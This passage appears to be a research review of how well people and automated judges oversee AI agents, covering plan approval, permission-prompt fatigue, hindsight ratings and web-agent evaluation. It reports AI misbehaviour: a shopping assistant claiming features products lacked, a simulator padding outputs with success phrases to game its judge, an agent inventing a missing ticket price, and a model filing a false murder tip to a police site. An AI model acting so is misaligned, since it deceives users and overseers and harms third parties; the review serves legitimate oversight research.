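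These were true-or-false questions, which people who guess get wrong half the time, so the survey probably overstates how many people firmly hold each false belief. More respondents were "most worried" about the letter for a tropical depression (29%) than the one for a major hurricane (26%), which suggests that some misread the question or weren't paying attention. The Utah experiment is better evidence that the cone itself causes the error about size, because it compared two pictures of the same forecasts.

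The National Hurricane Center later tested a version of the map that adds storm watches and warnings for inland areas, and made it standard in 2026, according to its *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season*. Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas* describes a survey of people in Florida and Georgia who saw either the old or the new version. The new version helped people identify areas under a watch, but not areas under a warning. It didn't change how much risk they perceived or whether they intended to protect themselves.

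In 2026 the National Hurricane Center began testing a cone made from ellipses, and it expects the storm's center to stay inside each ellipse 90% of the time. People who think the cone contains every possible path would be wrong less often, but the new cone wouldn't correct people who think a wide cone means a big storm.

### Wind farms before and after construction

Developers who want to build a wind farm often submit photomontages, which are photographs of the landscape with turbines added. Once the turbines are up, anyone can stand in the same place and compare the image with the real view. Takacs and Goulden made this comparison in *Accuracy of wind farm visualisations* for two wind farms in Norfolk, England, one on land and one at sea, using the observations of 134 people who viewed the finished turbines. They note that people often think such images understate the turbines' size and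 effect on the view.

The study examines the focal length of the lens, which affects how large the turbines look in a print. A picture reproduces the real view only from one distance:

correct viewing distance = focal length × enlargement

An accurate photomontage can make wind turbines look too small if people view it from too far away. If a photographer uses a 50 mm lens and a sensor 36 mm wide, and prints the image 36 cm wide, the print is ten times the width of the sensor, so the correct viewing distance is ten times the focal length, or 50 cm. A 150-meter turbine 5 km away is 15 mm tall on that print, and from a meter away it looks half as tall as it should. On a phone screen 14 cm wide, the correct distance is about 19 cm, which is closer than most people hold a phone.

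Downes and Lange compared planning images of landscape and architecture projects with photographs of the completed sites. A photograph shows whether the builders followed the picture, but not how visitors respond to the place. Residents' opinions of a finished wind farm are also an imperfect check on the image, because residents may have grown used to the wind farm or dislike its noise. Takacs and Goulden asked how closely the image resembles the view, which avoids some of these problems but doesn't show whether a better image would have changed a planning decision.

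### What the picture lacks and what the reader misses

One way to tell whether a mistake comes from the picture or from the person reading it is to ask if a careful expert could answer correctly from the picture alone. If not, the picture lacks the necessary information, and training its readers won't help.

| Picture and question | Could an expert answer from it? | Change that helped | Remaining problem |
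|---|---|---|---|
| Blender image: why are the trees missing? | No | Adding one fact about the code | Someone has to find the fact |
| Error bars: how often is B higher, if A and B are independent? | Yes | Animated outcomes | Worse estimates of a widely spread average |
| Error bars: how often is B higher, if A and B move together? | No | Animated outcomes | Viewers have to watch many frames |
| Score forecasts: is the player worth the price? | Yes | Removing the line for the average, in most cases | People still pay too readily when forecasts are wide |
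| Hurricane cone: does its width show the storm's size? | Yes | Separate paths | People overrate the danger under a line |
| Older hurricane map: is an inland town under a watch? | No | Adding inland watches | No change in perceived risk or plans |

When people misread charts, designers also gain some influence over their decisions. Stretching a chart's axis moves two forecasts further apart without changing either, and people who look only at the distance will probably be quicker to pay. Earlier research reviewed by Kale and colleagues found that the scale of an axis changes how important a difference looks. Their own experiment kept the axis fixed and varied the spread, so the effect of stretching the axis on decisions to pay still needs a direct test.

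## Approving plans and advice before the consequences are known

Before an agent books a flight or deletes a file, it can show its user a plan, or the exact command it intends to run, and wait for approval. Mistakes are easiest to stop at this point, but the user also has the least information about what the action will do.

### Trusting good and bad plans equally

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested plan approval with 248 people recruited online. For each of six everyday tasks, an agent based on GPT-3.5 wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, which ran in a simulated environment. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

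The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5, and three of the six original plans had faults. They asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. The table covers the 63 participants who could not change anything. The paper reports how often their trust matched the plan's rating, and the trust percentages are derived from that.

| Task | Rating of the plan | Participants who trusted it | Correct results |
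|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book a return flight | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of people trusted the faulty plans and 87% trusted the good ones. By the researchers' measure, trust was well placed about half the time, but only because half the plans were good. People who could edit the plan did no better on this measure.

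That measure compares trust with the plan's rating, which is an imperfect guide to the result. Someone who trusted the credit card plan counted as wrong, although it usually worked, and someone who trusted the Japan plan counted as right, although it almost never worked. Participants don't do much better when trust is compared with results, because trust stayed between 79% and 94% while success ranged from 0% to 98%.

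The currency plan put both trades into one step, but the agent carried out only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. A tutorial had explained this rule, and participants with editing rights could fix the plan by pressing a "split step" button, but only 10% to 13% of them got a correct result. Editing also damaged plans that had been fine. When the agent carried out the plan without further checks, the success rate for the alarm task fell from 95% to 75% among people who could edit.

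He and colleagues think people trusted the faulty plans because they looked plausible. The plans were clearly organized and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

Reading the plans carefully would not have been enough either. Of 717 cases with a top-rated plan, 235 still ended in a wrong result. In about half of these, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, and in nearly all the rest it failed to produce a valid action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, argues more generally that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later action.

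Approving each action gives people a chance to catch such errors. In the Japan task, the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could check each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, but more than three quarters of them still ended up with a wrong result, although they could have compared the itinerary with the request.

Today's agents are far more capable than GPT-3.5, so these success rates are weak evidence of how well they perform, though a better model's faulty plans probably look at least as plausible. The participants also had little at stake. They earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result and risked none of their own money. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action next to each step of the plan, or having the agent simulate the whole task so that the user can see the result before deciding whether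 to step in.

### Fewer problems, but no better at fixing them

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent in a live web environment, with 48 participants. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did much less to improve people's ability to correct a problematic action once it was visible. Whether people stepped in also seemed to depend on whether they recognized that a risky moment needed their judgment.

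This doesn't contradict the earlier study, in which editing lowered the average quality of the plans, because one study counted problematic actions and the other counted correct results. A plan may keep an agent from taking problematic actions even if the person who approved it missed its faults, so plans may make agents safer without making their supervisors better at spotting mistakes.

Professional developers don't rely on plans alone. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning together with the agent, watching it work and reviewing what it produced.

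### What a 97% approval rate means

Coding agents often ask for permission many times in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

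A 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. Users would also approve 97% of commands if 3% were dangerous and they rejected exactly those. Suppose instead that only one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users reject 3% of the safe ones. They would approve 96.9% of all commands if they caught every dangerous one, and 97.0% if they caught none. When dangerous commands are rare, the approval rate barely depends on how many of them get through.

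To measure how often people approve dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with the text of a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run the command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, and the other 86.4% approved it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach the 50th prompt.

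The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted, so people working on their own projects may be more careful.

Anthropic published these figures to support a product change. In auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, checks each action, and it blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped 6 that it had allowed. The announcement doesn't include the number of safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053.

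Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

The text of a command isn't always enough to judge it by. The command `git reset --hard` throws away uncommitted changes to a project, which is harmless if there are none. Anthropic's classifier therefore receives the current state of the project before it classifies such commands. A person who sees only the command would have to check the project's state dozens of times a day.

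Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. This suggests that they read plans more carefully than permission prompts, but the rate doesn't measure how often plans are wrong, because people also reject sound plans when they change their minds or think of something to add.

### Rating advice before and after the purchase

People also judge advice early when they rate a chatbot's answer before acting on it. The shopping assistant in *Machine Bullshit* learned from such ratings to claim features that products didn't have. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing raters a simulated consequence of the advice before they rated it.

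Their main experiment also used a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three to choose from. The assistant can see a table of features and prices, but the customer has to ask. The researchers scored the customer's real benefit as follows:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scores −1.
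- Buying a product with the feature scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable choice scores 1.

A customer who rates the conversation immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. The rating reflects what the customer believes, as in Lang and colleagues' theory. A hindsight rating instead depends on an outcome from a world model that isn't given the conversation.

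Suppose the customer is considering a television that lacks 8K, and that at its price the purchase is worth 1 with 8K and −1 without it. If the customer thinks there is a 50% chance that the television has 8K, the purchase looks worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. If the assistant falsely says that it has 8K and raises the customer's confidence to 90%, the purchase looks worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. In the simulated outcome, the customer finds out that the television lacks 8K, and the purchase is worth −1. A false claim can still affect what the customer buys, but it can't give the television 8K, so the assistant no longer gains by making it.

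The researchers trained models on immediate ratings and on hindsight ratings, using a larger language model to play the customer and simulate the outcomes. When they trained Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the real benefit fell below zero. When they used hindsight ratings, satisfaction and real benefit both rose. Training Llama-3-8B to recommend restaurants and university courses gave similar results.

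They then tested two versions of the Llama-3-8B shopping assistant on 200 people, who rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 before and after learning how their purchase turned out.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who would return the product | 64% | 23% |

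Before they knew the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both assistants, although one left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. Their early ratings did not correlate significantly with how much they actually benefited when the assistant had been trained on immediate ratings, but they did for the other assistant. So an early rating can be informative when the adviser is honest, but people couldn't tell from the conversation which adviser was honest.

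The 200 participants saw only ten shopping scenarios, so the exact figures may not carry over to other products. People who bought nothing received no new information, so a customer whom the assistant had wrongly talked out of a good purchase would never have found out. Similarly, the loan applicants who were refused in D'Amour's example never had a chance to repay.

Simulating the outcome was easy here because the correct answer was in a table of features. The researchers argue that hindsight helps even if the world model is sometimes wrong, since its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer. Checking whether a television has 8K is much easier than predicting how a career change will turn out, and the researchers also say that simple simulations may not be enough when advice has consequences over many stages.

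### Asking about behavior that nobody has tried

An earlier method, ReQueST, asks people about imagined behavior so that an agent can learn what is dangerous without doing it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, describe it as a cycle:

1. Software learns a world model from recordings of an agent, for example one that moves at random.
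2. It uses the world model to invent sequences of behavior that would be useful to ask about.
3. A person labels each moment in a sequence as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. A reward model learns from the labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. The agent then uses both models to plan its actions.

The software looks for four kinds of sequence: those the reward model is unsure about, those it scores very highly, those it scores very low, and those unlike anything the person has labeled before. The high-scoring ones let the person catch a mistaken reward before the agent acts on it. For each kind, the software picks the sequence τ that maximizes

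*J*(τ) + λ log *p*(τ)

where *J* measures how useful the question is, *p* is how likely the world model considers the sequence, and λ sets how much realism matters.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. During training it started near the goal and rarely went near the trap, but in the final test it started on the trap's side. With ReQueST, the reward model recognized every unsafe position and the agent never entered the trap. Methods that collected feedback only on behavior the agent had tried never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

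A program that knew the correct answers supplied all the labels, so these experiments show which questions are worth asking but not how well people answer them. Unrealistic sequences were essential in the trap task, but the most realistic ones worked best in a car racing game. Reddy and colleagues note that people may find unrealistic sequences hard to interpret. People can also misjudge realistic ones. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp would have scored high on realism, and a person shown it from the same angle would probably have approved it again.

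Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the idea with real people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a 3D world where an agent would later collect apples while avoiding falling off a cliff. Contractors then spent 10 hours watching generated clips and drawing a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment. The agent ate two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than an agent that learned by ordinary trial and error. Most of the remaining falls happened while the contractors themselves were exploring.

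The researchers also trained a version without any recordings of falls, and its agent was about as safe. The contractors had given low scores for being near the edge, so they didn't need to see a simulated fall to warn against one. This works when people can already recognize the danger.

In a more recent version, people produce the imagined behavior themselves. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, had users drive a car for a few minutes inside a learned simulator, where crashes are harmless. The users then compared pairs of clips and gave a reason for each choice, such as one car driving onto the grass. A choice made for safety can count more in training than an ordinary preference. This could make the car safer in the ways users had named, but it sometimes worsened the car's performance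 or other aspects of its safety.

### A simulator that learned to report success

Rehearsing a plan, showing customers an outcome and asking about imagined behavior all require a simulator that predicts failures as readily as successes. For an agent that uses software, the simulator can be a language model that predicts the text a tool will return.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes such a model, trained to imitate websites, command lines and other tools. During reinforcement learning, a judge model scored each predicted result for qualities such as factual accuracy and consistency. The simulator learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. This raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

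They made three changes:

- For some of the data, a program checked whether the prediction was right, and these checks supplied a tenth of the reward.
- The judge had to compare predictable content with the real tool's output and accept only an exact match, so praise added there earned nothing.
- Software passed only the predicted result to the judge, without the simulator's reasoning, which could also contain praise.

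The case exposes a gap in the argument for hindsight ratings. A shopping assistant can't influence a world model that isn't given the conversation, but if that model was trained to get a judge's approval, its errors may still be biased towards predicting success. A user who rehearsed a payment in such a simulator could see a confirmation for a payment that the real bank would have refused.

The choice of training data can have a similar effect. *Qwen-AgentWorld* removed recordings of websites and apps in which the environment had failed, for example with a page error or a CAPTCHA, because such failures hide the connection between an action and its result. But real websites fail in these ways, and a simulator trained on few such failures may predict too few of them, as robot world models do with failed grasps.

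*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) instructs its simulator not to help the agent and to reproduce the errors the real environment would produce. The simulator must also look up rules and examples drawn from real recordings, and cite what it relied on for each prediction. A developer can then trace a predicted success back to a recorded one, although the real tool may still behave differently next time.

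## People checking a computer-use agent through its trace

Users who approved an agent's plan still have to decide afterwards whether it did what they wanted, and reading its trace is usually easier than checking the result directly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, studied how well checking the trace works in Magentic-UI, the interface from the restaurant cart case. Each of their three studies had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used AI agents before.

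### What the interface shows

Magentic-UI runs a *computer-use agent*, which operates a web browser and other programs much as a person would. One panel contains text:

- the user's task and the agent's plan
- a description of each action and the reason for it
- a short summary of each group of actions
- a final answer, with a summary of how the agent reached it

The other panel shows the browser live while the agent works and saves screenshots at regular intervals. Clicking an icon next to an action opens the matching screenshot.

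The agent writes the plan, the descriptions and the summaries. The live view and the screenshots come from the browser, so a user who looks at them can notice when the agent's account is wrong.

### A pizza, some recipes and an aquarium

In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. The researchers checked the final results by hand, leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

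| Task | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a pizza from a named restaurant to the cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three items, but the cart held two |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | Usually, the agent didn't scroll through the appetizer section |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | Most often, the agent estimated a youth price it couldn't find |

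These figures measure how often the person and the agent together ended up with a wrong result. They aren't false approval rates, because some participants noticed a problem but couldn't fix it or didn't mind it.

The one wrong cart belonged to the participant described earlier, who believed a false log. This participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order.

The aquarium task asked how much two adults and two children would save with annual passes instead of day tickets if they visited four times a year. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made one up. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the correct answer either. Overestimating one child's day ticket by $5 would overstate the savings by $20 over four visits.

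Many participants concentrated on the final answer, and several looked further only if something in it seemed unlikely. That strategy catches absurd answers, but a savings figure based on a guessed ticket price looks just like one based on the real price. Others had doubts but didn't follow them up. One said, "I'm just gonna trust it," after noticing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

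The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, whose residents can get different prices by ticking a box. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching the live view at the right moment. At the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the user *was* a resident. The assumption seems to have depended more on the website's layout than on information about the user.

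The correct result wasn't always clear. The aquarium's prices change from day to day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. One of the three also saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and called this "probably good enough." The researchers scored generously, accepting the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else.

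### Three ways to summarize a finished task

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter summaries:

- The *flowchart* shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The *citation* design describes the answer and how the agent reached it in a short text. Clicking an underlined phrase opens the supporting screenshots.
- The *specification* has a checklist of what must be true for the answer to be correct, and a list of assumptions the agent made. For a question about Friday train tickets, one requirement might be that the search covers only Fridays.

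Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, tested all three designs. They imagined they had given the agent a question and were returning to find it finished. Each design came with three questions from AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, and the agent had answered two of them wrongly. The full trace was always available next to the summary.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
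|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments of wrong answers | 39% (9 of 23) | 52% (12 of 23) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| Correct judgments of right answers | 92% (11 of 12) | 83% (10 of 12) | 100% (12 of 12) |
| Average time per question | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

Participants could also say there wasn't enough information to decide. The researchers counted this answer as correct for some questions, so the 39% for the flowchart doesn't mean participants approved the other 61%.

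With every design, people judged right answers much more accurately than wrong ones. The evidence for differences between designs is weaker, because each design had its own questions and the errors shown with the specification may have been easier to spot. The specification also led the flowchart by only six correct judgments on wrong answers. Even if all 46 judgments were independent, that 26-point difference would have a margin of error of about 28 points, and they weren't independent, because the same twelve people judged the same few questions.

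If the specification did help, it may have done so partly by being inconvenient enough to send participants back to the full trace. They went back eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. One participant found the specification confusing and reported having to check the whole trajectory. Participants liked the original Magentic-UI display least overall, but the eight who also ranked the displays for checking put it first because of its detail.

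The researchers made all the summaries by hand and followed the trace even where it was wrong. If the agent wrote that it had met a requirement when it hadn't, the checklist showed the requirement as met. Such a checklist can reveal a step that the agent reports skipping, but it makes any false claim by the agent easier to believe.

### Why a reasonable process persuades

When participants in this second study accepted a wrong answer, they often said they did so because the agent had approached the task sensibly. Six of the twelve gave this kind of reason. "I think I could follow a similar process as it did," one wrote.

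This way of judging has some merit. Five participants gave the same reason for trusting an answer that was right, and six used the agent's process to find errors or gaps. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, which the question required. An unreasonable process is good evidence that an answer is wrong, but a reasonable one is good evidence that it is right only if wrong answers usually come from processes that look unreasonable.

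Suppose an agent is right half the time. Its process looks reasonable in 95% of the cases where its answer is right, and in 80% of the cases where its answer is wrong. Then

P(right | looks reasonable) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) = 54%

Seeing a reasonable process raises the chance that the answer is right only from 50% to 54%. If the process looked reasonable in just 20% of the cases where the answer was wrong, the chance would rise to 83%.

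Language models are good enough at choosing plausible steps that people in a study by He and colleagues trusted faulty plans as much as good ones. Many of the remaining errors happen when the agent carries out a step. An agent that gets each of ten sensible steps right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. A flowchart of those steps looks the same whether or not the agent carried them out correctly, which would explain why participants did worst with it.

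People also tend to check what is easy to check. In the third study, nine of the twelve participants checked calculations and four compared screenshots with the text, but they often missed errors elsewhere. The arithmetic in an aquarium answer can be correct even if the agent guessed one of the prices.

The trace lists only what the agent did, so it omits a recipe section the agent never scrolled through or a better website it never opened. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had evidence "for all the criteria that I can think of." Participants wanted to see which information the agent had looked for and failed to find, and one preferred the specification for this reason. This participant said the other two designs conveyed confidence when there was little reason for it.

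### More confidence in wrong answers

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Users could click a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshots, with the important parts highlighted.

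Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with a copy of the original without live view or chat. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers varied which answers went with which interface, so the comparison was fairer than in the second study. Participants had about five minutes per answer, could use a browser freely, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

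| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching an error | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

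Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants no longer rejected any right answers. The false approval rate was 46% with both interfaces.

The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the original interface, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one (3.64 against 5.05), so double-checking the approvals they felt unsure about would have caught some of their mistakes. With the new interface, they were slightly more confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones (4.82 against 4.71), so low confidence was no longer a sign of a mistake.

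The researchers suspect the green check marks are to blame. As in the second study, someone had added them by hand based on the agent's own reasoning, so a false claim in the trace could get a check mark.

One possible reason accuracy hardly changed is that many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which would have helped them equally with either interface. Several said they wouldn't make this effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. Accuracy might therefore be lower with both interfaces in ordinary use, and the difference between them could be larger or smaller.

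### What twelve people can show

The paper reports these differences as *Hedges' g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations. For two separate groups of judgments, with n₁ and n₂ judgments in each,

g = (average with new interface − average with original) / s × (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9))

Here s is the standard deviation within the groups, and the last factor corrects for small samples slightly exaggerating the effect. When participants caught an error, they were 41 seconds faster on average with the new interface, and s was about 62 seconds. With 13 judgments in each group, the effect size is −0.67 × 0.97 = −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

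| Measure | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time when catching an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time for all answers | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Accuracy for all answers | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

According to the paper's abstract, the new design reduced the time participants spent finding errors. But the confidence interval for that result (the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data) includes zero, so the design may have made no difference or even slowed people down a little.

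The study also does not rule out an effect of the interface on accuracy. A rough calculation that treats the judgments as independent suggests that people could catch as many as 28 percentage points more of the wrong answers with the new interface than with the original, or as many as 28 points fewer. A difference that large would matter a great deal to a developer.

Of the nine intervals in the paper, only the one for false confidence excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. If the interface had no effect on anything and the nine measures were independent, there would still be about a 37% chance that at least one interval excluded zero. The false confidence result also compares 11 wrong approvals with another 11, which may have come from different people and questions. The result is a good reason to run a larger study, but 0.85 is not a reliable estimate.

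Across both interfaces, participants accepted the wrong answer in 22 of 48 cases, although the researchers had asked them to check and they could look up anything they liked. Given the small sample, the error rate for similar people and questions is probably between a third and 60%. But all 48 cases involved just four different wrong answers, and the researchers preferred questions that no single screenshot could settle. The rate could be much lower for simple tasks such as filling a shopping cart.

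The agent in this study used GPT-5, while the one in the second study used the older GPT-4o. A newer model makes fewer mistakes on many tasks, but these results don't show whether its remaining mistakes are easier or harder for people to find. In a real product, software would also need to produce the highlights and checklists, and it would make mistakes too.

### A false tip that went unnoticed for ten weeks

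On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's assignment was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send tips about open cases.

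*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the tip, which began, "I may have information regarding this case." The model then claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

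Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. Two days later it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this and other incidents and says the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact."

The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed it had never reached homicide investigators. In their statement, they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

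## Recorded web tasks judged by experts, rules and models

Participants in the Magentic-UI study took about four minutes to check an answer and still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. Developers who compare web agents have hundreds or thousands of runs to check, so they usually use a program or a judge model. Researchers have tested both against experts who read the same recordings. The programs mostly err by rejecting good work, while judge models can either reject good work or accept bad work. The experts' labels are also open to dispute.

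### What a recording contains

A recording preserves the agent's trajectory, which Lù and colleagues write as

o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ

Each *o* is an observation of the browser, each *r* is the agent's stated reason, and each *a* is its action. An observation includes a screenshot and the page's *accessibility tree*, a text outline of its buttons, links and labels.

There are three common ways to score a recording:

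- *Experts* read it and decide whether the agent achieved the goal.
- *Rules* are checks that someone programmed for the task in advance. *WebChoreArena* (2025) describes the kinds used in WebArena, a benchmark that runs on private copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. They compare the agent's answer with a reference text, compare the final web address with the expected one, or inspect the page for the change the user wanted.
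- A *judge model* reads part of the recording and gives a verdict. Designs differ mainly in which part it reads.

### The same agreement with opposite errors

Lù and colleagues built AgentRewardBench to test these scorers. It contains 1,302 recordings from five benchmarks, made by agents using GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, all far behind today's models. Six experts on web agents labeled the recordings. They could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough, and they discussed disagreements until they settled on a label. To check the labels, a second expert labeled the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs, and the two success labels matched 89.3% of the time.

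The researchers tested the scorers on 1,106 of the recordings. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages they published.

| Scorer | Approved, of 295 successes | Approved, of 811 failures | Precision | Recall | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 165 | 32 | 83.8% | 55.9% | 85% |
| Most precise judge model (GPT-4o) | 245 | 106 | 69.8% | 83.1% | 86% |
| Judge given summaries of page changes | 243 | 220 | 52.5% | 82.4% | 75% |

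The rules and the GPT-4o judge agreed with the experts almost equally often, but they made different mistakes. The rules rejected 44% of the successes and approved 4% of the failures, while the judge rejected 17% and approved 13%. Because most runs failed, three in ten of the judge's approvals were wrong.

For the judge in the last row, one model described what had changed from each page to the next, and a second rated the run from those descriptions without seeing the pages. The summaries and the weaker model, Llama 3.3, could both have contributed to the judge's low precision. But when Llama 3.3 instead read the agent's actions and reasons, along with the final page, its precision was 67.7%, so the summaries were probably the main cause.

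Seeing the final page made little difference to another judge, GPT-4o mini. Its precision was 64.5% with the final screenshot and 60.7% with no view of the final page, so it must have relied heavily on the agent's actions and stated reasons. Even incorrect reasoning from an agent can sway a judge model. Judges also missed parts of the request. When a user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal, the agent stopped after adding it to the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

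Judges were even worse at spotting unwanted side effects, such as extra purchases. The experts found actions that could cause them in 72 of the 1,106 recordings. The GPT-4o judge flagged roughly 860 recordings, including most of the 72, which is too many for its flags to be useful as a warning.

These errors also affected comparisons between agents. The table shows success rates on WebArena.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
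|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts put GPT-4o 9 points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, but the judge and the rules both put Qwen2.5-VL ahead. The judge overrated Qwen2.5-VL by 19 points and the other agents by 5 to 9. The rules underrated Qwen2.5-VL by 4 points and GPT-4o by 17.

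### Rules that check the wrong thing

One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered correctly with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, but the rule accepted only the park's name and rejected the sentence.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that the rules of five benchmarks had scored as failures. They concluded that 16 (10.7%) were successes and that another 7 (4.7%) involved broken tasks, such as reading the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery. The comparable figure in AgentRewardBench is 14%, since 130 of the 909 runs that the rules rejected there were successes. The 44% from AgentRewardBench is the share of successes that the rules rejected. The two results aren't independent, because Dong and colleagues took most of their runs from AgentRewardBench.

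*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed failed runs by a newer model, GPT-5.5, on 165 tasks. Correcting the errors raised its measured success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Neither audit checked runs the rules had approved, so their corrections could only raise success rates.

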